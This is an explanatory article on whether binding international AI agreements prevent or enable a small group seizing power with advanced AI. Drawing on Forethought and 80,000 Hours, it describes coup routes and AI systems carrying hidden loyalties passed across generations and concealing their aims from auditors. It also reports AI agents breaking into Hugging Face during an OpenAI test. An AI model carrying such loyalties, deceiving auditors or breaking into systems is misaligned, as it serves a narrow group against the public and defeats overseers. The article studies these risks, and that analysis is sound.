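# International agreements on AI and the concentration of power: whether binding rules prevent a takeover by a few people or create the means for one

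## What is a human power grab, and what would a binding agreement be?

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), a "human power grab" means a small group of people who control advanced AI systems seizing largely unchecked power. The group might be a head of government with a loyal circle, the leaders of an AI company, or both working together. Some people think this danger grows because no binding international agreement restrains the race to build such systems. Others think an authority strong enough to enforce an agreement would itself be the most dangerous concentration of power.

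The dispute is mostly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time and the projects that build them, and about the superintelligence that may follow. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best human experts at almost every task. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). An American official who uses the term after that date may therefore mean AI in general.

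### Power grabs, AI takeovers and ordinary inequality

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants even when others resist, a definition they adapt from the sociologist Max Weber. They set three conditions for extreme concentration of power. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire the power, that actor or group must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Researchers often call this entrenchment lock-in.

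Ordinary inequality usually doesn't meet the criterion of entrenchment. A company with four fifths of its market is rich and can set prices, but rivals can undercut it, a competition authority can break it up, and voters can elect a government that taxes it. Stead and Hobbs note that repressive regimes and severe inequality already cause deaths, but they draw the line at whether the people who lost power still have some way to win it back.

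A human power grab overlaps with this concept but is not the same thing. The term refers to an act, whether the group takes power by force, by legal manoeuvre or through hidden loyalties built into AI systems. Stead and Hobbs also include slower routes, such as a developer that makes its AI widely available but still captures almost all the economic gain because of how the market works. Nobody seizes anything in that case, but power may still become concentrated. Conversely, a junta that uses AI to take a capital and falls eighteen months later has carried out a power grab without reaching lock-in.

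In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control against human wishes. Distinguishing this from a human power grab matters because a remedy for one can leave the other untouched or make it worse. Much safety research tries to make AI systems reliably do what their operators intend. A system that obeyed its operator perfectly would pose no risk of an AI takeover, but it would be ideal for an operator who wanted to seize power. A human power grab could also lead to an AI takeover, if a group seized a country with AI systems that it later failed to control.

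### Four kinds of international arrangement

International arrangements on AI differ in how much authority they create. Voluntary pledges, in which governments or companies state what they intend to do, create the least. The only penalty for breaking one is a damaged reputation.

A limiting agreement is much stronger. States accept a legal duty to forbid or cap certain kinds of AI development, such as training runs above a set size, while states and companies still own the laboratories and data centres. The parties need verification, a way to check that the others are complying, and the serious proposals rely on inspection for this. Inspectors would look chiefly at compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI, because it consists mostly of specialised chips in large buildings. Researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties of this type, but no government has adopted one. Chatham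 House, the London policy institute, says the two leading powers hold back because China cannot accept outside access to confidential models and training processes, and the United States sees no reason to bind by treaty an industry it could regulate at home.

In a joint project, several states build or hold the most advanced AI together in one organisation. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for what it calls bridge powers, mid-sized economies that cannot reach the frontier alone. Members would pool computing centres, researchers and data, with the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. The project would add a third centre of power beside the American and Chinese developers without placing limits on them. If a joint project instead included the leading states and shut out everyone else,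 a single organisation would hold the strongest systems in the world.

A general world authority would have power over states on many matters and the means to compel them. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top and no effective rival. A world government would be a singleton, and so would a state or company with a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. Both camps in the dispute therefore fear much the same outcome but disagree about what would lead to it.

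A binding agreement is one between states that creates legal obligations, though it may provide for no inspectors or penalties. Because a voluntary pledge can provide for outside auditors without creating any legal obligation, whether an agreement is binding does not determine its place in this ranking.

Much of the argument is between people who have different arrangements in mind. In September 2026 Trump told the United Nations (UN) General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, as Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports. He was rejecting something close to a world authority. The next day Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked the Security Council for modest limiting agreements that every member state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons,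 along with common standards for testing models, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Trump's stated reason was that he would not stifle growth, which is a different objection from the fear of tyranny.

The mismatch also reflects a real disagreement about where enforcement would lead. A cap that a state can break without penalty restrains very little, and every way to strengthen it (wider inspection, sanctions or, as a last resort, force) gives more authority to whoever enforces it. Critics of a treaty expect that authority to grow until no one can control the enforcer, while advocates expect it to stop at something like arms-control inspection.

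People who fear concentrated power can take either side of the debate over binding rules. Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models, told the same Security Council meeting that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies and everyone else, and between a few countries and the rest. He recommended open-source models, which spread capability rather than cap it.

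### Who controls compute and chips

Few actors control the means of building frontier AI. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union (EU) 5%, according to a November 2025 paper by Abecassis and colleagues. Measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit, the paper's chart for October 2025 shows 1,079,000 in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the six other members of the G7 group of rich democracies combined. The paper draws on a count of large AI supercomputers by the research group Epoch AI, so the proportions are more useful than the totals. As of December 2026, the figures are about a year old.

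National shares don't show how few organisations own the machines inside each country. According to Stead and Hobbs, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two thirds of global AI compute. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia's products made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors.

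Rising costs keep newcomers out of frontier AI. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the cost of the most expensive training run would rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They judged that no mid-sized country could sustain a frontier programme alone without something like a war economy.

These figures support both sides of the dispute. If three companies own most of the machines, a small group would have to win over or coerce fewer people to control the machines. Inspectors would also have fewer owners and suppliers to watch, which makes an agreement to limit AI more practical than one to limit a technology that anyone could build in a garage. Owning data centres gives a company only part of the control over AI, because cloud companies rent capacity to AI developers, who decide how to train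 a model and what instructions it will follow.

### The international rules that exist in December 2026

No international agreement in force limits how capable an AI system may be or who may build one. Existing arrangements vary considerably in how legally binding they are.

| Arrangement | Legally binding? | Whom it covers | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Yes, but not yet in force | States that ratify it, and the EU | Each party, at home |
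| EU AI Act | Yes | Companies that sell or use AI in the EU | The European Commission and national authorities |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | No | Nobody | Nobody |
| Declaration by 22 countries on human control of AI | No | The countries that adopted it | Nobody |
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel | No treaty | The two governments | Nobody |
| US–China understanding on military AI | No; unwritten | The two governments | Nobody |
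| Pax Silica | No | 26 signatories | Nobody |
| White House Accord | No | Six companies | The companies themselves |

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, describes its convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), and the signatories include every G7 member. Signing alone does not make a state a party, and only the EU has ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, and at least three of them must be Council of Europe member states, which the EU is not. Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, the entry in the Dutch government's treaty register, showed no other ratifications at the start of September.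 Even if enough other signatories had ratified that month, the convention could not have taken effect before January 2027.

The convention's exemptions matter more to the question of power grabs than its slow progress. It obliges parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, all of which a seizure of power would violate. But Article 3 lets a party exempt activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that they still respect international law and democratic institutions, and it excludes national defence altogether. A head of government would use the army and the security services to seize power. Each party chooses how to deal with private companies, and the EU has declared that it will do so through its AI Act.

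The AI Act is the strongest law in the table, because any company doing business in the EU must obey it, wherever its head office is. It too exempts military and national-security uses. A code of practice guides developers of general-purpose models on how to comply, but Chatham House calls it "highly contested and non-binding". The EU allocated €1 billion to implementing and enforcing the act. Chatham House also points out that regulators mostly lack the computing resources to test frontier models, and so depend on what developers choose to show them.

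Recent UN activity on AI has produced advice and speeches. In 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the UN has also set up a forum for discussion, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can give orders to a state. On 21 September 2026 the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The same day, a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway issued a joint declaration insisting on human control of AI. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) recounts both events. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls, welcomed the week's calls but found them short of practical measures.

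The Security Council, by contrast, can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, but its 23 September meeting was a briefing. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Britain and France spoke for international rules and China for stronger regulatory frameworks, while the White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulatory body and wanted cooperation to focus on sharing best practices. The United States and China each hold a veto in the Council, so it cannot adopt anything binding without the consent of both.

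During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, those two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) agree on these points. Such a channel can keep an accident from turning into a crisis, but it does not restrict what either side builds.

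Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump announced afterwards that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, though he had previously argued that regulation would help China to lead. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has published what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the presidents had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry said that AI should remain under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat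 algoritmus*, which adds that Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions on nuclear weapons in human hands. If the new understanding holds, it would make a power grab slightly harder, because a ruler who needs human officers to approve an operation still needs their cooperation. At present, nobody outside the two governments could tell whether either was keeping to it.

The United States and China are also gathering partners. The US-led Pax Silica aims to secure AI supply chains among its 26 signatories and reduce their dependence on China. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding members. It now has 37, mostly from the Global South. *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, likens the two groups to NATO and the Warsaw Pact but concedes that the comparison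 is loose, because Pax Silica is a political declaration with no duty of mutual defence and Kazakhstan belongs to both groups.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 often comes up in the same discussions, but it is not an agreement between states. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters, "They're going to police themselves". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and a board committee that receives all the reports. The accord sets no consequences for a breach. MercoPress reports that Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at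 the University of Sydney, objected that the accord lets the companies "define what counts as safety".

Those four layers could do real good at a company that worries about accidents, but they offer little protection against a power grab by the company's own leaders. Infosecurity Magazine lists the risks in the text as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems, but not what a chief executive might order a model to do. The final check is a committee of the same company's board. Görgen (2026), a critic of the accord, stresses in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the audit reports. Görgen also describes a private body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning since July, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees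 that the laboratories would have to create it without the government. Six days before the accord, he had told the Security Council that the most important decisions about AI could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone".

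## How could a small group use advanced AI to take power, and how likely is it?

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. A president who wants to close parliament needs soldiers to block the doors, officials to administer the emergency decrees and taxpayers to pay for both. Any of them can refuse, and if enough refuse at once, the order fails.

Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, focused on this dependence in a September 2026 essay written in a personal capacity for the company's blog. Ball describes the modern state as the product of a long bargain between the owners of capital, the holders of political power and everyone else. Ordinary people had a place in the bargain because they staffed the army, the police and the bureaucracy, and taxes on their wages and production paid for the state. Ball quotes the philosopher David Hume's observation that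 rulers have "nothing to support them but" opinion.

Automation could end the bargain. Autonomous weapons and robots may let a state use force without the cooperation of soldiers or police officers, and the output of data centres may replace wages as the main source of tax. AI could also do much of the bureaucracy's work. People might still vote, but a government that ignored them would lose little that it needed. Ball borrows the phrase "parchment barriers" from James Madison, who helped draft the US constitution, to describe limits on power that exist only on paper.

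Rulers' need for other people's cooperation was never a very strong check on their power. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the researcher Rose Hadshar for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. A dictator can evidently govern with the cooperation of a minority. Today that minority includes a large part of the army and civil service, but AI might shrink it to a handful of people.

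Some governments already advertise their first steps toward replacing staff with AI. The political scientist Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, reports that the head of the Russian state broadcaster RT has boasted of news presenters who don't exist and whose homes the police will never search. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials. This year the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Ministers have reasons to exaggerate such plans, and a government that can replace its clerks with AI is still far from being able to replace its army.

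### Loyal workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar explain how a small group could use AI to seize power. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at the skills most useful for doing so, such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They wrote in April 2025 that such AI was far beyond the systems that existed then.

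The number of AI workers matters as much as their skill. Forethought calculates that a leading project could run between one and ten billion copies by 2030, each working around the clock, if AI systems did as much work per unit of computation as a human brain. For comparison, 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Whoever directs that many people has to persuade them that the work is at least acceptable, which might not be necessary with an AI workforce.

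Much therefore depends on whose orders the AI follows. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so a request that military AI obey the head of state can sound routine, but it creates a problem when an order is illegal. A human soldier can refuse such an order when it is given, whereas the designers of a military robot have to decide in advance what it will do. Forethought describes a hypothetical case in which developers train robots to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first. Those robots would sometimes carry out an illegal order that helped a coup.

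Instructing the robots to put the law first would help, but the instruction is hard to specify. In a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may each claim to be acting lawfully. Commanders may also distrust a weapon that decides which orders are lawful. Forethought does not expect AI systems to be blindly loyal to leaders by default, because legislators and the press would scrutinise anything that governments and armies used. It worries most about wars and emergencies, when leaders want systems quickly and few people can object.

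An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the institution that uses it while working for somebody else. Forethought considers executives at a leading AI company the most likely people to arrange this, especially once AI does most of the work of building new AI and few human employees are left to notice. Each generation of systems could then pass the loyalty to the next, and it could eventually reach systems used by governments or militaries.

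This danger is harder to assess than open loyalty to a leader, because nobody knows whether detection will keep up with deception. Researchers have already built demonstration models that conceal their aims. Forethought judged AI deception in 2025 to be basic and easy to discover, but both deception and the methods for detecting it will improve. An outside auditor might also have weaker AI than the company it audits, and might not see enough of the model or its training data to find concealed aims.

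A small group would gain less from all this if its opponents had equally good AI. A president with a brilliant AI strategist, for example, would face a legislature, courts and newspapers with strategists just as good. Forethought describes two ways a few people could end up with capabilities nobody else has. First, the number of frontier projects could fall, because costs are rising, because a government might merge the projects for security, or because the first project to automate AI research might get far ahead of the others. Second, access could narrow inside each project. Companies use their models internally for months before releasing them, and they may never release the most dangerous capabilities. Once AI systems do the research, human researchers no longer need the best models, so access might be limited to executives and a few officials.

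The dangers also make one another worse. In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, the US government merges frontier AI development into a single project in 2030 for national security and gives its director broad authority. Nobody intends a coup at this stage, and each early step has a respectable reason. The director then replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to the director, and uses them to give later systems a hidden loyalty. The project is so far ahead that no outside body can detect this loyalty. The armed forces buy the systems, and the director eventually uses them to depose the president.

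### Military coups and the erosion of democracy

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions, because the rest of the army stood aside. Mature democracies have almost no coups, since their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Because a small force can be enough, a coup could become possible well before the whole army is automated. Plotters would need to control some autonomous forces and keep the rest of the military from intervening.

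The table sets out the routes that Forethought describes, with the main obstacle to each.

| Route | What would happen | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Military AI follows one leader's orders even when they are illegal | Armed forces take care over chains of command and are cautious about full autonomy |
| Hidden loyalty | Military AI secretly serves someone outside the chain of command | Armed forces vet and test what they buy |
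| Hacking | A group with far superior hacking ability disables some autonomous forces and takes control of others | One flaw rarely opens every system, if the systems differ |
| Secret build-up | A group uses AI to design and manufacture its own weapons | Building an army is slow and visible, so a government can step in early |
| Erosion from within | A head of government uses AI to win elections, watch opponents and remove checks on the office | Courts and legislatures resist, and officials refuse orders or leak them |

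Most of these obstacles weaken if one AI project is far ahead of the others. Its AI might then design most of a country's military systems, giving them all the same flaws, and the armed forces might have nobody else competent to inspect the work. Military rivalry also weakens the obstacles by making caution seem dispensable.

The secret build-up depends on the most assumptions. It requires AI that can run factories as well as laboratories, and a government that either fails to notice or acts too late. In Forethought's version, a company first builds a large, legal industrial base of robots and factories, and starts making weapons only when the government tries to break the company up. This is more plausible than a hidden arsenal, but the government would still have years of visible warning, unless AI progress shortened that to months.

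Erosion from within requires the least, since it needs no robots and builds on what elected leaders have already done in several countries. Many governments lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. Cheap AI labour would let them enforce every rule against an opponent, or watch far more people. Loyal AI could also replace the officials who now refuse or report improper orders, including those in bodies that check the executive, such as electoral commissions. A leader with exclusive access to AI that was better than any political strategist or lawyer in the country could do much of this without openly breaking a law.

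A coup in one country would not by itself give the plotters control of the rest of the world. 80,000 Hours points out that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, and no country has more than a quarter of the world's income. Forethought answers that very rapid AI progress might let one country dominate all the others, and whoever seized that country would then dominate them too. This applies to the United States and perhaps to China. A coup in almost any other country would be a disaster only for that country.

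### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar thinks that focusing only on active power grabs misses other dangers. Power could also become concentrated while every institution stayed formally in place. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, said that active power grabs feel like the most obvious threat.

One argument is that as AI takes over more kinds of work, less income will go to workers and more to the owners of the data centres, the models and the companies that use them. Governments would then lose a selfish reason to look after their citizens. At present, healthy and contented people produce more, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, a government could neglect its citizens without becoming poorer. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which states that rely on oil or mineral revenue tend to become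 less accountable to the people they govern.

Meanwhile, the owners might become rich enough to influence institutions easily or to work around them. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI. Fearing China, the US government puts all AI development under a council of officials and executives, and Apex gets three of the nine seats. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and its partner 60% of the computing power used for American AI. The council's economic models predict collapse if the merger fails, and the president's proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 the executives could seize the council but do not need to.

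The scenario involves a hidden loyalty as well as economic power, because the council's AI systems run on Apex's technology and subtly favour Apex. Hadshar acknowledges that experts disagree about whether power grabs, wealth or control over information matters most, and worries mainly about the three in combination.

Economic usefulness is also only one source of political power. Retired people add little to production, but governments in most democracies still seek their support because they vote and because courts and officials uphold election results. Falling wages would therefore not disempower the public unless the courts and the civil service also weakened, which depends on who staffs them.

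*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes the same reasoning further. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation. Once machines are more competitive, anyone who keeps people involved loses ground to those who don't, and companies use their growing wealth to shape the laws and opinions that might have restrained them. None of this requires anybody to seek power. Hadshar expects a few people to end up in charge, but Kulveit and colleagues expect humans in general to lose their influence, and the winners of one decade may be pushed aside in the next.

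### Would institutions resist, and would rivals keep up?

Gunitsky, writing in *Foreign Affairs* with the security expert Bruce Schneier, doubts that rulers can escape their dependence on people. Dictators have usually preferred loyal subordinates to able ones, because an able general is also the best placed to mount a coup, and their governments are incompetent as a result. AI seems to let them avoid this tradeoff, since it can watch subordinates more closely or replace them.

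Officials in China have already resisted being monitored. The country's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

A ruler who replaces subordinates with AI depends instead on the engineers who build, maintain and retrain it, and cannot judge their work. Gunitsky calls these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and later auctioned off the throne. They could decide which warnings reach the ruler, or delay them by a few hours during a revolt. Governments seem to know how much they need such people. When technology workers began leaving Russia in 2022, the Kremlin offered them deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages.

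Most autocracies can't build frontier AI and have to rent it from abroad. For example, OpenAI and Oracle will operate the UAE's flagship data centre under American law. In June 2026 a US export-control order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic shut them off for every customer until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A ruler who ran the state with rented AI could likewise lose the ability to govern.

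Forethought replies that if AI comes to automate AI research, it can do the engineers' work too, and a ruler could replace them as well as the soldiers. Gunitsky limits the claim about engineers to "the foreseeable future" and mentions one prominent researcher who expected full autonomy soon. The two sides agree on the politics and differ mainly over how long AI will need people to run it. Even if it needs them for decades, a few engineers are a poor substitute for millions of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, because they could bring down a ruler and nothing would oblige them to give power back to the public.

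Other doubts concern whether a small group would have exclusive access to the most advanced AI. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observed in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all been within a few months of one another in capability. 80,000 Hours lists developments that could keep several companies in competition. Progress might come to depend less on very expensive training runs, so that more companies could compete, or the feedback loop of AI improving AI might stall, letting companies that had fallen behind catch up. The economist Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, sketches a hopeful scenario in which citizens use AI agents to check politicians' statements against the evidence and against their earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise.

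A gap of a few months is reassuring only while progress stays at its present speed. Forethought argues that if AI greatly accelerated AI research, the same few months could put the leader enormously far ahead of its rivals. Cotra also thinks the leading company could gain unprecedented power, particularly if AI systems start to improve one another rapidly. Close competition between public products is also weak evidence that companies are evenly matched in the military and hacking abilities they keep to themselves. Page's fact-checking agents would help voters resist a dishonest candidate, but they would be much less useful against a leader who no longer needed votes.

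The sceptics are right that none of this is automatic. Forethought itself argues that many people who would take power if it were within reach would not spend years plotting for it. Modest obstacles that a determined leader could remove, including the domestic safeguards that a later section covers, could therefore still prevent many attempts.

### Estimates of the probability

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend, meaning the alignment problem has been solved. The article comes from Forethought's newsletter, and its author shared it on the forum LessWrong in November 2026 under a username.

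The 23% figure is conditional on both assumptions, so someone who thought there was an even chance that both would hold would halve it to about 12%. The estimate also leaves out any group that seizes power and then loses it in an AI takeover. A coup confined to one country would not count. Because the threshold is 25 people, neither would rule by a few hundred oligarchs, though Stead and Hobbs might well call that extreme concentration of power.

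Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government allying with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, or roughly a third of the total risk. nonplus rates them as less likely mainly because the home government could notice the company's growing strength and step in.

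The ranges around these numbers are wide, and a careful person could halve or double the 23% without making any obvious mistake. nonplus describes the numbers as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are finer-grained gut estimates. Such a model can expose inconsistencies, such as judging each step of a route likely but the whole route nearly impossible. But it adds no new evidence, and there is no record of past superintelligences to check the inputs against.

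The ranking is better supported than the exact percentages. Anthropic's compliance with the June export order fits the view that a government can still stop a company, at least one whose activities it can see. The government's advantage would shrink if the company's systems had hidden loyalties or were far more advanced than anything the government could inspect. It would disappear if the head of government was working with the company. The president would provide the army and legal authority, the company would provide the AI, and neither would have much reason to report the other.

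An autocrat seeking more power through AI has already removed most domestic checks. The remaining obstacles are mainly other countries, so the outcome depends heavily on who is ahead in the international race to build AI.

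## Why would the lack of an agreement make a power grab more likely?

The argument for a binding agreement starts from the race to develop AI. Without enforceable rules, a state or company that slows down risks falling behind a rival, so nobody slows down much. Competitors in a hurry have reasons to skip public debate, keep their work secret and leave decisions to a few people. The project that finishes first may gain a decisive advantage over other countries, and the people who direct it might then be able to overpower anyone in their own country as well.

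Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out this argument in detail in *The Manhattan Trap*. They were writing just after a commission that advises the US Congress on China had recommended a programme like the wartime Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people. They accept, without trying to prove, two assumptions behind such a race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments know this and care above all about their own survival. They argue that if both are true, a race greatly raises the risk of war, of losing control of the AI, and of destroying democracy in the country that wins. A government that rejected these assumptions could avoid the conclusions, but it would also have no reason to race.

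Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also oppose racing in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They warn that the United States could lose, that the race could start a war, and that humanity could lose control of AI. They don't list power grabs among these risks, although they mention in one sentence, citing Katzke and Futerman, that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home. Much of the case against racing would therefore stand even if every leader were trustworthy, and it leaves open whether a race makes a power grab more likely.

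### Can anyone slow down alone?

Some of the people building frontier AI have asked for help in slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Under his plan, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support where the law made such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

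According to Fist and Khan in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed an open letter with a similar aim. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research.

The American and Chinese governments, whose consent matters most, were unreceptive to Amodei's call for a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing dismissed the call as a "Cold War playbook". China had some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei wanted a slowdown that preserved the American lead. He also backed restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

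Anthropic has slowed down a little on its own. On 30 November it announced that it had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

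The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects Anthropic's postponement of one training run to delay dangerous capabilities by much less time than the postponement lasts. In the group's model, dangerous capabilities arrive a median of two to three days later, an estimate the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

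Waiting before using a new model for AI research would do more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days with each new frontier model. Lifland predicts that if it kept doing this while AI took over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. This would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. These figures are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international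 deal.

Investors did not punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, although Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway. Anthropic lost more from a longer delay earlier in the year. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. Companies can evidently slow down on their own, but each delay reduces any lead they have.

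A national law could make companies in one country, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all wait equally long without a treaty. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames the rush on a handful of companies competing for market share and investors' money, and argues that regulation can change their incentives. An international agreement becomes necessary when a government refuses to pass such a law because it fears that a foreign rival won't wait. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt partly for this reason, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

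Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see no clear sign of it in what China says or does in public, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have almost entirely constructed the story that it is. The United States has not consistently acted like a country in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely believed. Even before a race is fully under way, an agreement could help by giving each government better information about the other, so that it relies less on its own fears.

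### When would two states hold back?

Game theory can show how much an agreement would have to do. Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to hold back from building superintelligence or race to build it, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below come from Katzke and Futerman, with A's first in each cell. Higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
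| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back and only 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Each state should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do. In this trust dilemma, each would hold back if it were sure the other would too, but fear alone can make both race. Racing while the other holds back is worth only 2 because Katzke and Futerman expect even the winner to face a serious risk of war, loss of control or the collapse of its own political system.

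Now suppose that racing alone is worth 12, because each state expects to dominate the world if it wins and thinks it can manage the dangers. A then does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 12 instead of 10 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true of B, so both states race and get 1 each, although both could have had 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and A would race even if it trusted B completely.

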